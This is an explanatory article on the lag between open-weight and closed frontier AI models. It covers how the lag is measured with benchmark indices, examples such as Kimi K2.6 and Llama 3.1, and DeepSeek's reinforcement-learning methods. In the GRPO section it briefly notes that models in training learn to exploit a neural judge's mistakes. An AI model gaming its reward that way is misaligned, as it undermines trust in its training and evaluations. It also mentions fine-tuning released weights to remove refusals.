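# How far open-weight AI models trail closed frontier models: the lag, its causes and how well it is measured

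## What the lag is and how it is calculated

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and the public can use it only through the developer's service, such as a chat website or a paid programming interface. The best closed models have led on broad measures of ability since at least 2023, and open-weight models have repeatedly matched their earlier scores after a delay of some months, called the lag. Careful estimates of the lag from the first half of 2026 range from about two to ten months, partly because they use different definitions and measuring scales.

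### Weights, licences and training compute

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for each possible next word. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine this calculation, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it or train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

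Open-weight models are usually less open than open-source software. Open-source software comes with the readable code needed to rebuild the program, under a licence that lets people use and change it freely. A file of weights is more like the finished program. Rebuilding it would require the training data and training code, and most developers of open-weight models withhold at least the data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, publishing both with its OLMo models. Licences also vary. In the model table accompanying its May 2026 estimate of the lag, the research group Epoch AI sorts downloadable models into unrestricted (such as DeepSeek-R1), restricted-use (such as Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 4) and non-commercial (such as Mistral Large 2). These differences don't affect the measurement of the lag, because Epoch AI's page of estimates, *Open-weight models*, counts a model as open-weight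 if its developer has made the core parameters public.

The operator of a closed model can monitor its use, block a customer or withdraw the model, but a developer cannot recall open weights or monitor their use once other people have copied them. The lag therefore roughly measures how long a new capability, including a dangerous one such as hacking, is available only through services that their operators control.

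Much of the argument about why the lag exists concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, about eleven times as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative because OpenAI has not published one.

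### Benchmarks and the closed frontier

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified has real software bugs to fix. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

The closed frontier on a given date is the best score that any publicly released closed model had reached by then. Companies use their models internally before launch and sometimes withhold the strongest ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reports that Anthropic's employees had access to its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. A lag measured against released models therefore understates how far open models trail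 the leading companies' internal models, and Epoch AI lists this among the reasons its own estimate may be too low.

### Lag, score gap and forward-looking lag

On a chart of model scores against dates, the closed frontier is a line that stays flat until a closed model breaks the record, then steps up to the new score. The best open-weight model is a point below that line.

On a chart of model scores against time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the open-weight and closed frontiers. It is the time between the date in question and the date when a closed model first reached the score that the best open-weight model now has. The score gap is the vertical distance, the difference between the best closed and best open-weight scores on the same day. When a company releases a stronger closed model, the score gap jumps at once, while the lag grows by a day each day and falls only when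 someone releases a better open-weight model.

The forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will need to reach today's closed frontier. It is a forecast, which adds uncertainty about future compute, talent and methods. As scaling01 points out, this is why most people who speak of "the gap" in months mean the backward-looking lag.

If both groups improved along straight lines, simple division would connect these quantities:

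- lag = score gap ÷ yearly gain of the closed frontier
- forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ yearly gain of the best open-weight models

The backward-looking lag equals the time followers will need to reach today's frontier only if both groups improve at the same speed. If the followers improve more slowly, they will need longer than that lag suggests. scaling01's trend lines for China and the United States in July 2026 put the backward-looking lag at about six months. On the same trend lines, Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until eleven months after its launch.

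That comparison is between countries, but people often use it interchangeably with the one between open-weight and closed models, because in 2026 the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. However, Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published weights. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, released on 31 March 2026, scored less than a point above Kimi K2.5, then the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch AI's table, so for about a week the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model were different systems. The difference in their scores was well within the uncertainty, but it could be larger in future.

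### One scale from many benchmarks

The lag is hard to measure with a single benchmark, because early language models would all score zero on FrontierMath, however much they differed, and recent ones all score near the top on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Developers also report results on different tests, so two models released a year apart may have few in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

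School examiners face the same problem when pupils sit different papers. They solve it with item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A pupil who does well on a hard paper gets more credit than one who does equally well on an easy paper, and the model estimates each paper's difficulty from the results. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings.

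The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to AI models. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Together they predict a score between 0 and 1:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The score rises towards 100% as capability increases and falls towards zero as it decreases, and the slope controls how fast. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150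 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply when their capability is close to its difficulty, but hardly separates them when it is far away.

Fitting the index means finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force the estimated capabilities to rise over time.

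The formula does not determine the scale. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. An ECI of 151 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a six-point gap is hard to interpret without relating it to another measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The lag avoids this problem because counting back to a particular earlier model depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching or shifting the scale does not change.

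Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch has also changed its statistical method since its May 2026 estimate. It now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible scores, and publishes the average. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores published in different months may therefore differ slightly.

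The ECI simplifies in two ways. First, it uses only the overall score on each benchmark, because question-level results are often unavailable, whereas standard item response theory uses results on individual questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would therefore double its weight. Second, the ECI gives each model a single number, although models have different strengths. In the paper's data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. The formula still accounted for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. That seems good enough for estimating a general lag, but the lag in a particular skill can be quite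 different.

### The alternative: a weighted average

The other widely quoted scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is much simpler. It comes from a company that tests models independently. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%. The weights differ within the categories. AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, is worth 15% of the index, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, is worth 5%. A gain of ten percentage points on AA-Briefcase therefore raises the index by 1.5 points, while the same gain on GDP.pdf raises it by half a point.

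A ten-point gain on a benchmark counts the same anywhere in a weighted average, but its value in the ECI depends on the starting score. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to about two ECI points and a rise from 85% to 95% to nearly six, because the logistic curve flattens near the top. The average must also fall between 0 and 100, while the ECI has no upper limit. scaling01 found that the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index correlate closely, but that a straight line between them fits badly. Stretching the ends of the Artificial Analysis scale with the inverse of the logistic curve cut the average error by 37%.

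scaling01 argues that the ECI is a better measure of the lag than the Artificial Analysis index, because nobody should choose the weights by hand and a plain average ignores how difficult each test is and how well it separates models. On this view, the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability. The argument has some merit, but the ECI also depends on human choices. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that its results depend on which benchmarks are included, and the paper's selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weights in a weighted average are at least explicit, and Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions, while the ECI combines Epoch AI's own test results with outside figures, some of them from the models' developers.

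The stronger objection to using the weighted index to track a lag over years is that its contents keep changing. Artificial Analysis (2026) released a minor update in August that introduced new grading models and a newer version of one test, and scores rose slightly. Larger revisions replace whole benchmarks. Scores are therefore safe to compare only when they come from the same version of the index.

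### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its ECI of 151.6 is the highest of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. No record-setting closed model has exactly that score, so calculating the lag means choosing whether to count from the one just above it or the one just below.

| Model | Access | Release date | ECI | Uncertainty interval | Months before Kimi K2.6 |
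|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | closed | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 146.9–157.7 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1–165.4 | 1.5 |

By the definition above, Kimi K2.6 trails the closed frontier by 5.0 months, counted from Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro. That was the first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's level, and it scored almost two points higher. Counting from a closed model that scored just below Kimi K2.6 gives a longer lag, because Kimi K2.6 has somewhat surpassed that model. If that model is GPT-5, the lag is 8.4 months. But OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro two months after GPT-5, and it scored a fifth of a point higher. That makes it the nearest record-holder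 below Kimi K2.6 and reduces the lag to 6.4 months. The two-month reduction comes from a score difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

One can also draw a straight line between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and find the date when it crosses 151.6, which is in late October 2025 and gives a lag of 5.8 months. scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines to the whole history of both groups, which treats the groups alike and shows whether the gap is growing. But the result then depends on the type of curve, and a smooth curve hides sudden breaks in the trend.

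The score gap on the same day was 6.1 points, measured to GPT-5.4 Pro, then the best closed model in the table. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by three days. By 28 May, the last day of Epoch AI's analysis, no open-weight model in the table had exceeded the previous open-weight high on the ECI, and the lag behind Gemini 3 Pro's release had reached 6.3 months. The lag is therefore shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, which is a good reason to average it over many days.

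As a check, dividing the score gap by the frontier's rate of progress should give roughly the same lag. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier models, closed and open, had gained 0.69 of the paper's raw units a year since spring 2024. Converted to the published scale using the two anchor models, that is about 16 points a year. At that rate, a gap of 6.1 points corresponds to 4.5 months, close to the 5.0-month lag.

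Overlapping uncertainty intervals in the table do not necessarily mean that two models are indistinguishable. Kimi K2.6's interval runs up to 159.3, above the central estimate for GPT-5.4 Pro, but much of the uncertainty is shared, because a refit on slightly different data can move many models up or down together. Epoch AI therefore draws repeated random samples from the benchmark scores, refits the index to each and compares the two models within every refit. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. For each day, Epoch AI then finds the latest date whose leading model still counts as caught up with under this test, and it averages the resulting lags.

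The rule is generous because an open-weight model can pass it while probably still being the weaker of the two. Sparse data make passing easier, because the two models' order changes more often when their estimates are noisier. For January to May 2026, the rule gives an average lag of four months, compared with six months if the open-weight model's central estimate must be strictly higher.

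## 2023 to mid-2024: Llama models and the first estimate of about a year

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, the best-known language model that people could run themselves was Meta's LLaMA. Meta had offered the weights to researchers only, a few weeks earlier, but they leaked almost immediately (Andy Matuschak, *LLaMa*, 2024). Over the next sixteen months, Meta, the French company Mistral AI and several Chinese companies published weights on purpose. Their best models improved from well below GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to above the original GPT-4.

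### From Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, this time under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. Meta trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about one twenty-fifth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

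Llama 2 was well short of GPT-3.5 and even further behind GPT-4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared old models on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), TriviaQA (factual questions) and MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions). The study scored models relative to the period's best result, which it set to 100, and averaged the four benchmarks with equal weight. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9.

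The gap between open and closed models depended on the model and the benchmark. In the published results surveyed by *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), the best open models already beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on some standard tests. The survey also reported a wide belief that models such as Llama 2 lagged behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B followed in December 2023. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains eight blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token. The model has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. A dense model, such as Llama 2, uses all its parameters for every token, so it takes much more computation to train and run than a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size. Mistral reported that Mixtral matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most of the benchmarks it tried.

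In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek took this design further with DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them per token. It was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the same rule of thumb, applied to the parameters in use, gives 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That matches Epoch AI's estimate and is about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. The model was still weaker than GPT-4. DeepSeek reported 78.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, on which GPT-4 had scored about 86% over a year earlier. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, DeepSeek-V2 got about 42%. But the gap to GPT-4 was small for a model trained with so much less compute, and DeepSeek kept the basic design for its much stronger V3 at the end of the year.

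In *clembench-2024* (2024), a benchmark in which models play dialogue games, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 55.25 points in June 2023, 41.18 in November 2023 and 24.94 in May 2024. The best closed score stayed roughly constant, so the gap narrowed because open-weight models improved. Meta's Llama 3 70B alone accounted for the last improvement, and some of the progress came from models getting better at following the games' formatting rules. No open-weight model had reached GPT-4's level by May 2024.

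Open-weight models narrowed the gap partly because the closed frontier was advancing slowly. Cloutier and colleagues attribute the slow pace to OpenAI's decision to make GPT-4's successors, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, cheaper and faster rather than smarter. This explanation fits OpenAI better than the whole industry. On the ECI, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a year later, scores 130.0. The frontier therefore gained about eight points in a year, around half the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated for the period from spring 2024.

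### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and, unlike Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2, is a dense model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta avoided a mixture of experts to keep training stable.

Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B by experiment. It trained many small models with compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, found the best balance of parameters and training tokens for each budget, and extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it planned to use. The extrapolation gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which matches the planned compute at six operations per parameter per token. This was almost fifty times the compute used to train Llama 2 70B.

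The main training run used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. During one 54-day period it stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed most of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The company then fine-tuned the model in six rounds, using example answers and comparisons between better and worse ones.

Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* describes Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4. Meta also changed its licence to let developers use Llama's answers to improve other models, a practice called distillation, which most providers of closed models forbid their competitors. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s, so Meta also published a compressed version that fits on one such server.

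With 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta had used nearly twice the estimated compute of GPT-4. It would be easy to conclude that open-weight developers in this period had to spend as much as the closed frontier to match it, but Epoch AI's figures support only part of that:

| Model | Access | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | closed | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 122.1 |
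| Qwen2-72B | open-weight | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | open-weight | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 122.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open-weight | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 125.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open-weight | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128.1 |

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored above GPT-4 with about a seventh of its compute, and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored about the same as GPT-4 with a tenth. By the summer of 2024, matching a year-old frontier model took fairly little compute. The *Impact Report*'s description also looks too strict, at least on this index, because Qwen2-72B came out six weeks before Llama 3.1 405B.

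Getting close to the newest closed models took a lot of compute. Llama 3.1 405B used about 40% more training compute than the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and still scored two points lower. It used nearly five times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family and scored just over two points higher. Mistral AI released Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, a day after Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4. Its November 2024 update scored 128.5.

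Many people at the time saw compute as the main obstacle. In November 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent, in his newsletter Import AI (2024). He noted that many Western frontier models used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and thought Tencent's team might compete with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had as much compute. Within two months, DeepSeek-V3 weakened the argument that compute was the main obstacle.

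### Epoch AI's estimate of about a year

Epoch AI published *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* in November 2024. Ben Cottier, who led the research, said the best open model performed as well as closed models had about a year before, and that figure became the standard estimate for the following months. According to TIME, the researchers analysed hundreds of notable AI models released since 2018 and compared the top open and closed models by their benchmark scores and by the compute used to train them. The benchmarks tested skills such as solving mathematics problems, answering general-knowledge questions and reasoning logically.

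The estimate of "about a year" is a rounded summary of lags that ranged from about 5 to 22 months across individual benchmarks, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models.

Comparing Llama 3.1 with the original GPT-4 shows how much the estimated lag can depend on the benchmark. According to Matuschak's notes, the 405B model scored 88.6% on MMLU, only two points higher than GPT-4, and the 70B model fell 0.4 points short. On HumanEval, the 405B model scored 89.0%, 22 points higher than GPT-4, and even the smallest model, the 8B, was ahead by 5.6 points. An open-weight model had almost certainly passed GPT-4's HumanEval score well before July 2024, so a lag calculated from HumanEval would be shorter than one from MMLU. Both would be correct, but the 8B model's ECI is 118.4, nearly four points below GPT-4's, which suggests that HumanEval alone is a poor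 guide to general ability.

The lag can also be measured in training compute (FLOP), as the time between the first closed model trained at a given scale and the first open-weight model to reach that scale. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4's compute 16 months after GPT-4's launch. Unlike benchmark scores, compute can't be inflated by training on the test questions, but the figures for closed models are often estimates. Compute is also a less direct measure of ability. According to TIME, Epoch AI included it because it had historically tracked capabilities well, but better algorithms sometimes allow open models to perform as well with less. Qwen2-72B, for example, matched GPT-4's ability with far less compute. In such cases, the compute lag overstates the lag in ability.

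TIME reported the study's forecast that the gap could shrink further if Meta released the weights of its next model, Llama 4, as most people expected. *Beyond the Binary* puts it more strongly, saying that Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly. It was reasonable to expect the release, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in July that future Llama models should become the most advanced in the industry, and that Meta, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, did not depend on selling access to its models. Still, the forecast relied heavily on one company's plans. Meta did publish Llama 4's weights in April 2025, but it was mostly Chinese companies that narrowed the gap.

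Epoch AI's researchers said the lag gives governments and AI companies time to study new capabilities. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told TIME that if the gap kept widening, safety policy could focus less on open models, since any danger would appear first in closed ones, which are easier to regulate. If the gap narrowed, policymakers would have to decide whether and how to regulate open models.

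### Four lags for one model

Depending on the measure, the same release can also count as almost twenty months behind or barely one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used another scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over several years. He calculated each model's backward-looking lag on the day its weights became public. For Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, the lag was 71 days, going back to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May.

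| Comparison | Closed model | Counted from | Time to Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues, average of four benchmarks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30 November 2022 | 19.7 months |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study, benchmark scores | first GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 16 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 71 days (2.3 months) |
| Epoch AI, ECI, if two points count as level | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 33 days (1.1 months) |

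Cloutier and colleagues take a closed model that was at the frontier at the start of a period, here GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ask when an open-weight model overtook it. In their data, Llama 3.1 405B did so, scoring 86 against 75.7. The 19.7 months are counted from the launch of ChatGPT, which is the date Epoch AI's table gives for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI first offered a model under that name in March 2023, and counting from then would give less than 17 months. The ten-point margin also suggests that a weaker open-weight model could have closed the gap sooner. When Qwen2-72B came out in June 2024, for instance, it was almost six points above the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ECI.

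Epoch AI's estimate of 16 months also uses a fixed closed model, but a much stronger one, GPT-4. It measures the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the release of a downloadable model about as good. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found a similar lag in a separate test on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, where Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Here too the open-weight model may have been better than GPT-4, which would overstate the lag. Llama 3.1 405B is six points above GPT-4 on the ECI, and on that scale Qwen2-72B had passed GPT-4 less than 15 months after GPT-4's launch.

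Raschka instead takes the open-weight model's score and finds the first closed model that reached it. This explains most of the difference between his lag of 2.3 months and Epoch AI's 16 months. By his reckoning, no closed model had reached Llama 3.1 405B's level until OpenAI released GPT-4o, about 14 months into Epoch AI's 16-month period, so he counts only the time after that release.

ECI scores broadly support Raschka's figure of 71 days, with GPT-4o at 128.4 and Llama 3.1 405B at 128.1. But 71 days may be a little short. His chart begins in May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out, so it is unclear how well it covers earlier closed models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, scored 126.8 on the ECI. That is 1.3 points below Llama 3.1 405B, a small difference for this index, and if the two models were really equal, the lag would be more than four and a half months.

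The same tolerance can shorten the estimated lag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored two points higher than Llama 3.1 405B on the ECI. If a difference of that size counts as a tie, Meta matched the best closed model 33 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release. If only central estimates count, Llama 3.1 405B was still behind, and the first closed model known to be ahead of it was GPT-4o.

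## September 2024 to January 2025: from o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B came out, OpenAI advanced the closed frontier again with o1-preview. It was the first publicly released reasoning model, meaning a model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which matched several of o1-preview's scores. The gap between the two releases was 130 days, or 4.3 months, whereas open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

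### What o1-preview changed

Earlier models could already work through a problem in steps when asked, and doing so improved their answers. OpenAI trained o1 to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to split hard steps into simpler ones, correct its own mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed.

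OpenAI reported that accuracy rose steadily with more compute, whether it was used for reinforcement learning during training or for working longer on each answer. Its graphs show compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. Still, both methods gave developers a way to improve a model without first training a larger one.

The gains were largest in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems and o1-preview 44.6%. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the score rose from 50.6% to 73.3%. People comparing the two models' answers preferred o1-preview for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI also published scores for the finished o1, including 74.4% on AIME, but the public could not use it yet, so o1-preview was the closed frontier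 in September.

OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought and showed users only a summary, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Rivals knew that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked and roughly how it scaled, but they had neither the algorithm nor the raw chains.

### DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it had released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model like Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2, but it is much larger and has more experts. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 61 layers. All but the first three contain one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 experts that a router can choose from. For each token, the router scores the 256 experts and picks the best eight, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

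The same rule of thumb as for DeepSeek-V2 gives V3's training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much computation as V3 for the same text. The design saves much less memory than computation, because the router may pick any expert and the computer has to keep all of them loaded. DeepSeek's example instructions for running R1, which is the same size as V3, are for 16 Nvidia H800 chips.

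Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train than dense ones. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router picks. After every training step, the software slightly lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, this method raised the score on the HumanEval programming test from 40.2% to 46.3%, while the MMLU score fell by about a point.

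DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. Rounding errors can then build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek limited them by scaling the numbers in small blocks, so that one extreme value could not distort the rest, and by keeping sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In two trial runs on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in an ordinary 16-bit run.

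Few of these ideas were new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture-of-experts language models back to Google's GShard in 2020 and argues that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. DeepSeek's achievement was making many known techniques work together at a very large scale.

V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on nearly all the tests that DeepSeek ran on both. It scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond against Llama's 51.1%, and 39.2% on AIME against 23.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still ahead of V3 on GPQA Diamond, with 65.0%. It also solved 50.8% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while V3 solved 42.0%.

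Some of V3's strength in mathematics came from an internal version of R1. DeepSeek had this reasoning model working in 2024, well before R1's release, and used its answers to train the released version of V3. When DeepSeek tested this kind of training on the older DeepSeek-V2.5, the score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the answers became about twice as long.

### Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

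DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, which had only learned to predict text. This training used no worked examples from people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewards based on simple rules. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

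DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in training tend to learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

The algorithm was DeepSeek's own Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward compared with those of the rest of the group:

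advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, and leaving aside the reward for format, the formula gives these values:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
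| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on training, as does a rare failure on an easy one. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason the base model matters, since it has to find the right answer occasionally before reinforcement learning can make that answer more common.

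Two other terms in the objective keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced this copy every 400 steps, because over thousands of steps the model needed to move a long way from its starting point.

GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less computing power and memory than the standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, in which the model may later reject what it wrote earlier. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO saves memory by doing without this network, although its way of calculating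 advantages introduces biases of its own. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a small model, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so the benefits of GRPO were mostly efficiency and simplicity. Researchers still use GRPO. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula with the same rewards of 1 and 0.

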